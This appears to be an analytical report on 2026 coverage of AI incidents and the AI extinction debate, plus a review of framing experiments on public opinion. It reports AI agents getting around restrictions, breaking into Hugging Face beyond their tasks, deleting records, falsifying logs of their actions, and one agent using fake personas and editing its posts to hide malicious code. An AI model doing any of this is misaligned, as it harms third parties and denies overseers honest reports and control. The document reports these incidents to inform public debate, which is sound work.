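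Companies also differed in whom they blamed. Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company, according to CTV News. Anthropic had also used Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described a misunderstanding between the two companies but said Anthropic would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Experiments can test whether readers blame a company less when a story calls its AI "rogue", and some have used this incident.

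### How the calming points held up

Commentators who wanted to reassure the public usually said that the safeguards were off, the model was pursuing the goal it had been given, and the hacks had done little damage.

The first point was largely true of the hacking tests, and OpenAI later produced evidence for it. The company reran the test with the instructions and controls that surround the public version of ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The evidence comes from the company that sells the product, but it supports Soltan's claim that safeguards make a large difference.

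Soltan's "only" was still too strong. OpenAI's agents had begun getting around their restrictions during training in May, weeks before the test that led to the attack. Anthropic's models had kept the safety training that is supposed to make them behave well without outside filters, but it was not enough. Anthropic's October report covered more than hacking tests, including the company's internal use of its models. Nobody had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to attack anything when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. In most of the cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

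The second point was also only partly right. Anthropic found that its models had kept trying to solve the exercises they were given, and AISI thought its agents had acted to complete their task. But OpenAI reported that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and worked for what they called a "swarm". Many had already found the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scoring system would also check how they had got it. The popular comparison with a student stealing the answer key was therefore close but incomplete.

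Pursuing an assigned goal is also different from following instructions. The neuroscientist Anil Seth said Anthropic's models were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do", and Ahmed quoted him with approval. Fortune had written of the OpenAI incident that "the AI didn't know it was hacking". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, that they recognised it as out of bounds, and that many looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions. These findings contradict Fortune's explanation and Noetel's remark that the model had made no effort to hide.

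Noetel's prediction that models would cover their tracks was more accurate. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project between July 25 and 28, days after his comment. It invented fake people to press for the code's approval, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Anthropic's September statement that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence was about four other incidents.

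The third point, that the damage was limited, has mostly held up. AISI found no real-world harm, partly because a human reviewer refused the malicious code. But Parry's "no harm done" was premature, since Hugging Face was still checking whether the attack had affected customer data. OpenAI later said its agents had obtained some private data from Hugging Face and copied private test material to a public page. In September, Anthropic said one of its models had downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records.

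Anthropic also had to take back one of its own reassurances. In July it had expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model stopped attacking once it realised that the target was real. When researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking. Anthropic concluded that the model may have stopped the first time by luck. It also admitted that it should not have used what its models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

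### The case for treating the hacks as a warning

The case for warning the public rests more on what the hacks showed about future risks than on the damage they did. Even while calming his audience, Parry thought the main lesson was that experienced experts had failed to predict what the model would do once they loosened its guardrails. Hausenloy's question about rural hospitals also looked ahead, to future victims. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the security think tank IST, placed three of the incidents at Level 2 on IST's own scale for loss of control over AI. OpenAI itself later called the hack a "warning shot".

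These speakers have interests too. A think tank that studies loss of control gains attention from such cases, and a developer's warning can also serve as promotion. The evidence is limited. AISI saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, almost all of them by one model, and said it could not tell how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. It asked readers for "caution and nuance" while saying that the behaviour was new and deserved attention, which was more informative than either "Skynet" or "nothing to worry about".

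Experts can object to talk of rogue AI and still warn about how AI is being developed. In *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, Woodward and Rogoyski called language about what AI "wants" unhelpful and alarmist. They blamed the companies for training models on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. They still supported an international agreement to slow development, because they thought companies were building systems they understood poorly.

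Newport's argument that OpenAI's staff had foreseen the danger leads to a similar conclusion. If the staff were surprised, the company did not understand its models well enough to test them safely, and if not, it understood the risk but ran the tests without adequate protection. Either would be a reason to expect more incidents unless the company changed its practices, whether or not the models had any will of their own.

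## Television scientists, columnists and video makers in the dispute over AI extinction

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI "believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that July's Hugging Face breach helped spur Coxon to speak out, although he thought the problem was broader.

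Former employees had given similar warnings before, but this time current employees agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied within hours that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted a third researcher, Samuel Marks, who said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Fortune (2026) noted that Marks was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic.

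Coxon described what AI researchers believe could happen by about 2030, while Hubinger gave his own estimate for a period ending in 2036. Some people who replied tried to refute the claim that everyone would be dead by 2030, which neither of them had made.

Television programmes covered the story immediately. Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that the companies were "compelled to race toward building a deadly technology", according to a post from the programme that The Daily Wire (2026) reprinted. He told CBS News that AI development didn't look very different from "Terminator". In Britain, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said on Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

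PBS News Hour reported that Coxon's post had more than 70 million views on September 9, and Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million in Fortune a day later. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so these totals don't measure how many people read the post or believed it. The public was also uneasy about AI before Coxon's post. Fortune (2026) reported that most Americans had already turned against new data centres in February and March.

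### Dangerous, but not the end of the world

Gary Marcus, the psychologist who in 2022 had dismissed the idea that LaMDA was sentient, answered on September 10 with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He defended Coxon against attacks on his character and accepted Coxon's account of what AI researchers believe, but doubted that those researchers knew much about the world beyond their technical work. In his view, machines are not trying to take over and are not yet superintelligent, though they presumably will be one day. Even if both were true, he argued, someone would still have to explain how this would kill every human, and he had never seen a good explanation.

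One reply is that people can foresee a defeat without knowing how it will happen. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster cannot name the winning moves but can be fairly sure of losing. Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, made a related point at the American Museum of Natural History in March. He said humans are dangerous because they could start with nothing in the savanna and work their way up to nuclear weapons, according to the transcript on the museum's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026). An AI with the same ability might kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, objected that this involved "an enormous number of assumptions".

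Schmidt's objection is fair, and the chess comparison assumes the AI has already become the grandmaster. But Marcus set his opponents an unusually hard test by asking how *everyone* would die. Marks had written of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", but a disaster that killed half of humanity would not refute Marcus.

Marcus has held much the same view of extinction for years. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but he did not sign a later statement on the risk of extinction, as CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported. On October 5, 2026, less than a month after telling Cooper not to worry, he warned on Fox Business that AI would cost lives and that self-regulation was not enough. Moriarty (2026) reported the warning under the headline *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. A reader could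 easily take him for a reassurer from the September headline alone, or for an alarmist from the October one.

His view of the technology's importance has changed more. In 2022 he doubted that language models would be important to the future of AI. By September 2026 he was calling for a boycott of the consumer products of the two best-known language model companies.

Cal Newport changed his tone within weeks. After the Hugging Face hack, he told readers outside cybersecurity that they personally had little to worry about. The day after Coxon resigned, he told readers in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that "all of this should make you angry". He still did not believe that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own, but he thought they could do great harm without being superintelligent.

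Newport traced the danger to systems with hacking tools, a language model without guardrails, few or no checks on their actions, and permission to run for days without human supervision. He wanted companies to stop making such systems more powerful, and thought this would barely reduce their expected revenue.

This is more useful than most of the September commentary because it names something a company could stop doing. However, companies build such systems partly to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it, and they would know less without the tests. The false murder tip in Philadelphia also came from a model that nobody had asked to hack anything, so the problem extends beyond Newport's category, even if the worst cases fall within it. His headline was also unfair, because Hubinger and Marks had described something they feared and he called it a threat.

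### Who gains from talk of extinction?

Several critics think that extinction warnings serve AI companies. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect, the British science writer Philip Ball (2026) argued that the industry has cultivated a myth of very clever men whose inventions are too deep for the rest of us to understand, and that calling the inventions deadly adds to the myth. He complained that journalists assumed that people who make a technology must know best, and rarely asked what Coxon and Hubinger based their claims on.

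Ball is right about the interviews, since Derbyshire could have asked Hinton how he arrived at his number. But Ball's account of where the idea of AI extinction came from contradicts his claim that the industry imposed it. He mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, published in 2014, the year before OpenAI's founders announced their company, and Stephen Hawking, who was not selling AI.

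Other well-known explainers had taken similar positions long before Coxon resigned. In a spring 2023 video, the comedian Adam Conover said people should worry less about a future superintelligence than about what technology companies were already doing to them. That June, the novelist and blogger Cory Doctorow described the imaginary story of an Air Force drone killing its operator as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats a company's exaggerated claims about its product.

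The philosopher Émile Torres used to study extinction risks as part of a movement that Torres now attacks. In a 2024 paper, Torres and Timnit Gebru argued that the people racing to build very powerful AI and many of those warning about it share the same utopian ideology. The two groups do share a history, which may explain why some people readily believe in the danger, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Some prominent people who hold this view, including Hinton, came to it after long careers in mainstream AI research.

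Marcus made the strongest claim about money. He wrote that a decade of doom talk had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time somebody predicted the end of the world. Investment did rise along with the warnings, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT's success both attracted the money and made people more worried. Marcus's claim needs evidence that investors respond to the warnings themselves, and he gave none.

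The September posts appeared weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, in an offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people mostly saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible gaffe or calculated fear marketing. The motive is hard to prove, as it was when OpenAI was accused of turning its hacking incident into an advertisement. Telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product would be an odd way to attract them, and even Marcus thought that some people at these companies sincerely believe what they say. Even if Anthropic profits from such warnings, that doesn't show whether they are accurate.

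### The case for alarm

Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued on September 23 in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

Tristan Harris, a former Google employee known for criticising social media, had been warning about AI since 2023. In a talk that March, he and Aza Raskin said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they couldn't control AI. The figure came from a survey question that only about 160 people had answered and that covered permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. The much larger survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran later that year gave broadly similar results, and so supported Harris's claim better than the survey he had relied on.

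These percentages are judgments, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Axios suggested that a researcher who says 10% may mean little more than that the technology is unprecedented and the uncertainty enormous. People outside the labs compare the number with the risks they accept from aeroplanes or medicines, and almost nobody would board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. A communicator who repeats the figure should therefore explain that it is one person's degree of belief.

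An uncertain estimate can still justify action. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of extinction talk, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The hypothetical 100 stories led to the same rule. The rule is sound, but someone could use it to defend almost any demand by imagining a terrible enough outcome. It supports investigating the danger and paying for precautions much more clearly than it supports any particular ban.

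Some security experts took the summer's incidents seriously but did not see them as steps towards extinction. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that they had generally been "security incidents". He declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work, but thought better security practices might be a more attainable place to start. But Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, pointed out that existing defences were developed against human attackers, who have to sleep, and not against 10,000 agents working together.

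Forlini, who reports on AI for Fortune, objected that Coxon had left people anxious without telling them what to do, which is a mistake according to Witte's theory of fear appeals. Coxon did want governments to regulate AI and slow it down, but he offered individuals little to do beyond pressuring politicians. Some campaigners have also begun to doubt this kind of message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it hasn't produced lasting public action.

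### "More good than bad"

On September 17, a reporter from the celebrity news site TMZ stopped Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist and television presenter, on a New York street and asked him about insiders who said that AI could wipe out humanity. TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026) reported that he acknowledged a "risk of taking us all over" but stressed the many good uses of AI. He wanted guardrails at the "edge" of the technology and called on company heads and world leaders to avoid a "mutual assured destruction scenario". TMZ gave the story a calm headline and a second one that ended, "But The Bad Can Kill Us!!!"

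TMZ also observed that a 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance of survival. That is true, but benefits and losses don't cancel out in the ordinary way when the loss is permanent and includes everyone who would have benefited. A better argument for Tyson's position is that AI may also save lives, so delaying it could lead to more deaths. How many depends on what is delayed. A ban on superintelligence need not stop doctors from using AI to read scans, just as Newport's proposal would leave ordinary coding assistants alone. Tyson seems to have had a similar distinction in mind when he spoke of the edge.

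He had already heard most of these arguments in March, when he hosted the museum debate where Soares and Schmidt spoke. Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia University, said she found it hard to see AI becoming so dangerous in the short term because "it's still math at the bottom". That is weak reassurance, because the same was true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face four months later. Schmidt said that a model that cheats would behave if people told it to follow every step. When Soares answered "Sometimes", Schmidt replied, "It will. It will, trust me." The agents in July knowingly broke the rules, which supports Soares's answer.

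### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

Marcus wrote below his September headline that constant attention to "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made AI's existing harms worse. This complaint is older than ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, records the worry that stories of superintelligence may distract people from more pressing problems. In June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

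If warnings about extinction distract individual people from AI's immediate harms, someone who has just read about extinction should care less about discrimination or disinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. Some participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about its immediate effects on society, and others about its benefits.

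The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more than extinction throughout. The University of Zurich quotes Hoes as concluding that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. That qualifier is appropriate, and the experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that talk of extinction necessarily distracts people from present harms.

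But newspaper space is limited, so stories about one risk can displace stories about another even if readers can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to institutional agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential programmes for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Participants in the experiments also saw only a few headlines, while television viewers in September saw Coxon on one programme after another for days.

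COVID-19 coverage crowded out news about other risks, but articles about extinction were probably too rare to crowd out news about AI's present harms, at least in the 27-country study of AI news. That study ended in 2024, so someone would have to repeat the count for September 2026.

Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the September alarm by arranging a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". The briefing might have taken senators' time away from discrimination by hiring software, or it might have interested them in AI regulation generally, including rules on hiring. Researchers could investigate which happened by comparing hearings, bills and grants before and after such alarms, but not by surveying individual concern. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* suggests that distraction is most likely when speakers talk abstractly about systems that don't yet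 exist and explicitly play down current harms, which few of the speakers in September did.

### Expertise, money and chatbots

Viewers had good reason to wonder who was qualified to speak. Coxon had about three years' experience of training language models, nearly all of it at OpenAI, since he moved to Anthropic in July 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). Ball called him a junior researcher, while Marcus thought it absurd to call him entry-level. His experience qualified him to report what his colleagues believed, but much less to judge whether they were right. Tyson is an astrophysicist, Newport is a computer scientist, and Conover is a comedian. None of these backgrounds is sufficient, because predicting human extinction would require knowledge of AI, biology, warfare and politics that nobody fully has.

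*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that people may judge AI risks differently outside their own field. In the study, 272 experts rated the severity of risks within their expertise, then chose their top three concerns from all 24 risks. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth when specialists rated severity. One possible reason is that people outside a field choose the risks that come to mind most easily. No risk was a top concern for more than 27% of the experts, so a presenter who says what "experts fear most" is probably simplifying a lot.

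Nearly everyone in the dispute had some interest in it. Tyson told the museum audience that he was part of the class action against Anthropic for pirating books, including nine of his. In September he mostly spoke in favour of AI, though the lawsuit might have given him a reason to attack the company. HackerOne and Trail of Bits sell security services, and both had signed an open letter calling for collective action on cyberdefence. According to Gizmodo (2026), Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, so he had planned for publicity, as most people with a serious warning would.

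Marcus objected to the "truly massive funding" behind groups that warn of extinction, which he guessed might be close to a billion dollars. Some money of this kind goes to video makers. In October 2025, Miotti's ControlAI sponsored a video called "We've Lost Control of AI" on SciShow, one of popular science presenter Hank Green's channels. Most sponsors pay for a mention of their product alongside the science, but a campaign group wants viewers to accept the science itself. Crediting the sponsor openly lets viewers allow for this, but they still can't tell whether the makers would have chosen the same subject or title without the money.

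In August 2026 Green faced a different question about his independence, when some viewers thought the phrase "I appreciate the pushback" in one of his videos sounded like a chatbot. Randolph (2026) reports in *Hank Green AI controversy raises questions for science communicators* that Green apologised and acknowledged relying heavily on ChatGPT for research. He called his relationship with the tool "not healthy" and planned to make videos more slowly.

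A chatbot that finds and summarises papers can shape a presenter's understanding before they start writing. For a video about AI danger, a product of one of the companies under discussion may have influenced which evidence the presenter saw. Other communicators told Randolph what limits they set on using AI. Joe Hanson, who presents Be Smart on PBS, uses it to work through complex topics but calls the audience's trust "our currency". Raven Baxter, a molecular biologist, prefers to ask other scientists about subjects outside her field.

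Green's viewers were right that he had been relying on AI, but he said he had written the phrase they took as evidence, "I appreciate the pushback", himself.

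## Experiments on how risk and benefit framing changes opinion

People who became more worried about AI in September 2026 may have been reacting to Jacob Coxon's resignation, the summer's break-ins or job cuts at their own firm. Asking what they had watched wouldn't identify the cause, because people who are already worried may seek out alarming programmes. Researchers therefore write two or more messages, randomly assign each person to read one, and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment spreads worriers, engineers and science fiction fans roughly evenly across the groups. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message is the likely cause.

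Many of these trials use a scale from 1 to 7 and report the difference between the groups' averages. An effect of 0.2, about 3% of the scale's six-point range, could mean that 20 people in every 100 moved up one point and the rest didn't move, or that 40 moved up one point and 20 moved down one. A large sample can show that such a shift is probably real, but not that it is big enough to matter.

Some researchers survey the same people before and after they read an article, which removes much of the variation between individuals. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* uses this design. As a check on the method, some participants read articles about severe, large-scale dangers from AI. If those articles did not change participants' answers, the method would probably not detect the effect of a few human-sounding verbs.

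### An article about benefits or an article about risks

In May 2024 Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen ran a survey experiment with 3,165 Americans. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else. A second group also read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits, and a third read a 405-word one about its risks. The two articles covered the same subjects. On education, the benefits article promised teaching tailored to each pupil, while the risks article warned that students might never learn to write properly and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

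The table shows how far each article moved the average answer from the control group's, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| How important is it that the federal government regulates AI? | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Does science overcome problems, or create new ones? (higher = overcomes) | No clear change | −0.22 |
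| Should scientists understand all future problems before releasing more AI? | No clear change | +0.31 |

The researchers also asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks and whether people supported its further development. Their paper reports identical results for both questions, +0.24 for the benefits article and −0.67 for the risks article. That could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely, so at least one of the two pairs is doubtful.

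Palm and her colleagues describe the effects as powerful. That is fair for beliefs about AI's impact, where readers of the two articles ended up 1.2 points apart, but less fair for regulation, where readers of the risks article differed from the control group by 0.21 points. Based on the paper's significance test, that difference is roughly 0.12 standard deviations. It would put the average reader of the risks article ahead of about 55% of the control group, compared with 50% if the article had no effect.

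The risks article changed beliefs twice as much as the benefits article, as one might expect from Slovic's work on trust. But the researchers wrote only one article of each kind, and the risks article may simply have been better. Each article also contained several arguments, so it is impossible to tell whether those about surveillance, job losses or schools had the most effect.

The researchers also weakened the comparison with the control group by dropping anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, because the control group had no article to read. The analysis included 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. The remaining readers may have been more patient, or more interested in AI, than the control group. Comparing the two groups of readers with each other is safer because the same rule applied to both.

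### When the message is one sentence long

A much shorter message had much less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment with 1,936 American adults. All of them received a definition of AI, and some also received one hopeful or alarming sentence. The hopeful sentence was about AI making people safer and solving the world's problems. The alarming one listed dangers and added that AI "could spell the end of humanity".

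The researchers combined three questions, on developing AI, funding research and banning it, into a score from 0 to 4, with 4 the strongest support. The average was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.50 with no extra sentence and 2.41 after the alarming one. Neither sentence produced a clear difference from the control group, and the difference between the hopeful and alarming groups was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. Palm and her colleagues, describing this experiment, reported support for developing AI of 59%, 58% and 55% in the three groups.

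Bingaman and colleagues also showed some people pictures, which had no clear effect on their own, even when they showed Skynet and a Terminator robot. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw these film villains with the alarming sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the Siri logo and an Amazon speaker with the hopeful one. Putting a picture of a Terminator above a story about AI risk may therefore strengthen the effect of the text. But these were the lowest and highest of 16 combinations, and comparing only the extremes exaggerates the gap.

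Longer messages may work better, but the trials differed in more than length. By 2024 many Americans had used or read about ChatGPT, which did not exist in 2020. The long article was about schools, jobs and surveillance, while the short sentence was about humanity as a whole. A fair test would give long and short versions of the same warning to people in the same month.

### Beliefs move further than policy

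Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested two messages on 2,142 Americans. One was that AI could cut the energy used by buildings, and the other was that AI might use as much electricity as a whole country. Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100.

The negative message made people's view of AI's environmental impact 29 points worse, and the positive one made it 21 points better. The negative message raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points. The positive message lowered it by 4.2 points, a change that could easily be due to chance.

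The two American trials found very similar effects when measured as a percentage of the response scale. A warning moved beliefs about its own subject by 13% in the trial by Palm and her colleagues and by 15% in the trial by Brodeur and colleagues. It moved support for regulation by about 3% in both. Even that 3% is uncertain in the second trial, because Brodeur and colleagues tested only for a change in the direction they had predicted. The result would fall just short of statistical significance in the usual two-sided test.

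One reason for the gap may be that support for stricter regulation had little room to rise, since it already averaged 42 without any message, on a scale that stops at 100. Reading 150 words on electricity also won't change people's views about government, which are older than their views about AI. And people who say AI is bad for the environment just after reading that it uses a lot of power may partly be repeating what they read.

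Messages changed support for a policy more when they addressed that policy directly. The text about efficient buildings raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. This suggests that communicators who want a particular rule should explain what it would do, because general alarm may not build support for it.

The negative message also affected opinions on subjects it had not mentioned. People who read about electricity became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity and planned to use chatbots less. The positive message had no such effect. The researchers note that the positive text was about buildings while the negative one was about AI in general, so the difference in scope, rather than tone, may explain the result. Still, concern about one danger seems able to spread to others, which fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines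 did not reduce worry about present harms.

### Does it matter who delivers the message?

The messenger effect is the difference a message's source makes when its content stays the same. Brodeur and colleagues tested it by attributing each text either to a scientific source or to a news article. The source made a clear difference to only one of the 14 outcomes they measured, whether people preferred an AI-enabled fridge to an ordinary one. If the source never mattered and the 14 tests were independent, there would still be about an even chance of at least one such result.

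Messengers may still matter despite this result. The two versions of each text were almost identical, with "the scientists note" in one and "the news notes" in the other, and a matching linked source, so readers could easily have missed the difference. The news versions also reported research, so both messengers were in effect passing on the same experts' views. An earlier trial on home heating, which Brodeur and colleagues cite, compared four kinds of messenger and also found that the content mattered and the messenger did not. But a sharper contrast between messengers can affect trust. When 1,059 people evaluated information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, they considered a scientist more trustworthy than an AI chatbot.

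The messengers in an AI incident differ much more than a scientist and a reporter do. Anthropic had a commercial reason to call the false murder tip minor, the Philadelphia police had a reason to be angry, and a former employee such as Coxon had given up a job. Readers may well weigh those motives. Brodeur's trial didn't test this, because neither messenger had anything obvious to gain.

*The hype effect* tested whether exaggeration in AI news makes scientists, journalists and news sources seem less credible. In the experiment, 622 Americans were randomly assigned to watch one of ten videos about AI in finance or self-driving cars. The videos varied in how much they exaggerated, whether the outcome was good or bad, and their source. Exaggeration had little direct effect on scientists' credibility. Ratings of journalists and news sources depended more on viewers' existing attitudes to AI,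 their emotions and the source of the video.

This offers scientists only limited reassurance. With about 62 people per video, a comparison between two videos could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Combining videos helps but could still miss small losses of credibility, which might add up over years of exaggerated stories. People who felt more anxious also found every kind of source less credible. The study did not assign people to feel anxious, so anxiety may have caused the distrust, or distrustful people may have found the video more unsettling.

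### Calling the system a machine

Some critics of AI coverage want reporters to stop describing AI as if it were a person. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, tested such descriptions on 862 people in Germany. Participants read an article that stressed either progress or risk, about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Each article had three versions, which described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way.

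The table adds up the published effects on trust in AI, measured on a scale from 1 to 7, starting from the risk article with a plain description.

| Description of the chatbot | Risk article | Progress article |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | +0.43 |
| Human-like | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Machine-like | +0.48 | +0.43 |

Progress framing raised trust by 0.43 only among people who read the plain description of the chatbot. Among those who read that it was precise and objective, people given the risk article trusted AI about as much as people given the progress article. Silva Luna and colleagues had expected the favourable descriptions to work best in the progress article. They suggest instead that these descriptions reassured people who had read about risks and were redundant for everyone else.

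A reporter who calls the system "precise" in a worrying story may therefore cancel much of the worry. Machine-like wording is not always neutral, since "precise" and "objective" are compliments. A description such as "a program that predicts likely words" might have had quite a different effect.

People's existing relationship with AI was more strongly related to their trust in it than either kind of wording was. Each extra point on an index of their attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and use of it was associated with 0.76 more points of trust. This is a correlation, and because the index includes attitudes, it partly reflects the fact that people who like AI trust it.

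A second experiment, with 868 people, suggests that an article's effect may not last once people use the technology. Participants read a hopeful or worrying article about AI and labour shortages, then chatted with a bot about connecting brains to computers. The article had no detectable direct effect on their trust in the bot. People who had read the worrying version were slightly more afraid, and more fearful people tended to trust the bot less, but the estimated indirect effect through fear was only 0.05 points. The change of subject may also have weakened the article's influence. An article about chatbots, followed by a chat on the same subject, would be a stricter test of whether the effect lasts.

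The Germans' answers also show a weakness of online surveys. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer to every question in more than one block. That would have removed about three quarters of the participants, so they loosened the rule before analysing the data. Some people do hold uniform opinions, but others were probably clicking through as fast as they could, and such answers tend to hide real effects.

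### Telling people that AI isn't conscious

The closest thing to a test of a calming explanation comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American communications think tank. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends telling people that AI finds patterns in large amounts of data and "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI might one day take over seemed reassured by this explanation and began to talk about AI as a tool that humans control.

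The reassurance worked by moving from a claim about whether AI systems have agency to a claim about how serious the incident was. AI systems may not be conscious, but it doesn't follow that people can control them, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need consciousness to break into its servers.

The FrameWorks Institute mentions a different drawback: people may start to think AI is objective because it lacks human failings. It therefore advises communicators to explain how people choose the data and design the system. The institute's concern fits the German result, where machine-like wording raised trust.

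The FrameWorks Institute tested ways of explaining AI in three randomised surveys of 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. According to its methods supplement, describing the people involved in AI at every stage made participants about 4% to 6% less inclined to believe that AI doesn't need humans. A text comparing AI to an amplifier of society's biases reduced the belief that AI is unbiased by 4%.

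These changes are modest and probably the most favourable ones, because the institute tested 32 messages against several sets of questions and published figures for only a few of them. It also asked survey respondents whether they supported policies such as independent audits and a new federal regulator, but the published figures cover only beliefs about AI. The institute's advice that its framing will build support for regulation therefore rests mainly on what people said in groups and interviews.

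### One victim or many

Reporters often begin a story with one person who was harmed. Tabi Ward, Michael Noetel and colleagues tested whether opening this way makes people more worried about AI. Noetel later warned the public about the Hugging Face attack, so he has a view on the subject.

The team wrote short stories about several AI dangers, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. The researchers asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia how concerned they were about AI, gave each person one story, and asked again.

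Concern rose after every story, but more after those about an individual victim. Participants also found these stories more vivid, and the researchers' analysis suggests that vividness explains the difference. An older explanation is that an identified victim is the whole group at risk, while a thousand victims may be a tiny part of a country. The experiment can't rule this out because it varied the type of story, not vividness itself.

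The most compelling story was a hypothetical one about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. The others came from news reports. A communicator could therefore worry people more with a hypothetical incident than with a real one.

How vivid a story is doesn't reliably indicate whether it is true or important, as parents' stories about MMR showed. The false murder tip had no victim for a reporter to interview, but it may reveal more about how AI agents behave than a moving story about a single deepfake. Individual cases are a good way to get attention, provided the reporter then explains how common they are.

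### Focus groups and the Hugging Face attack

The research company Engagious used the summer's events in a different kind of test, the dial test, in which people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. Engagious was looking for a script that would build support for AI safety rules.

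In the first round, on July 28 and 29, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, on August 13 and 20, an account of the Hugging Face attack replaced the executives' warnings. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

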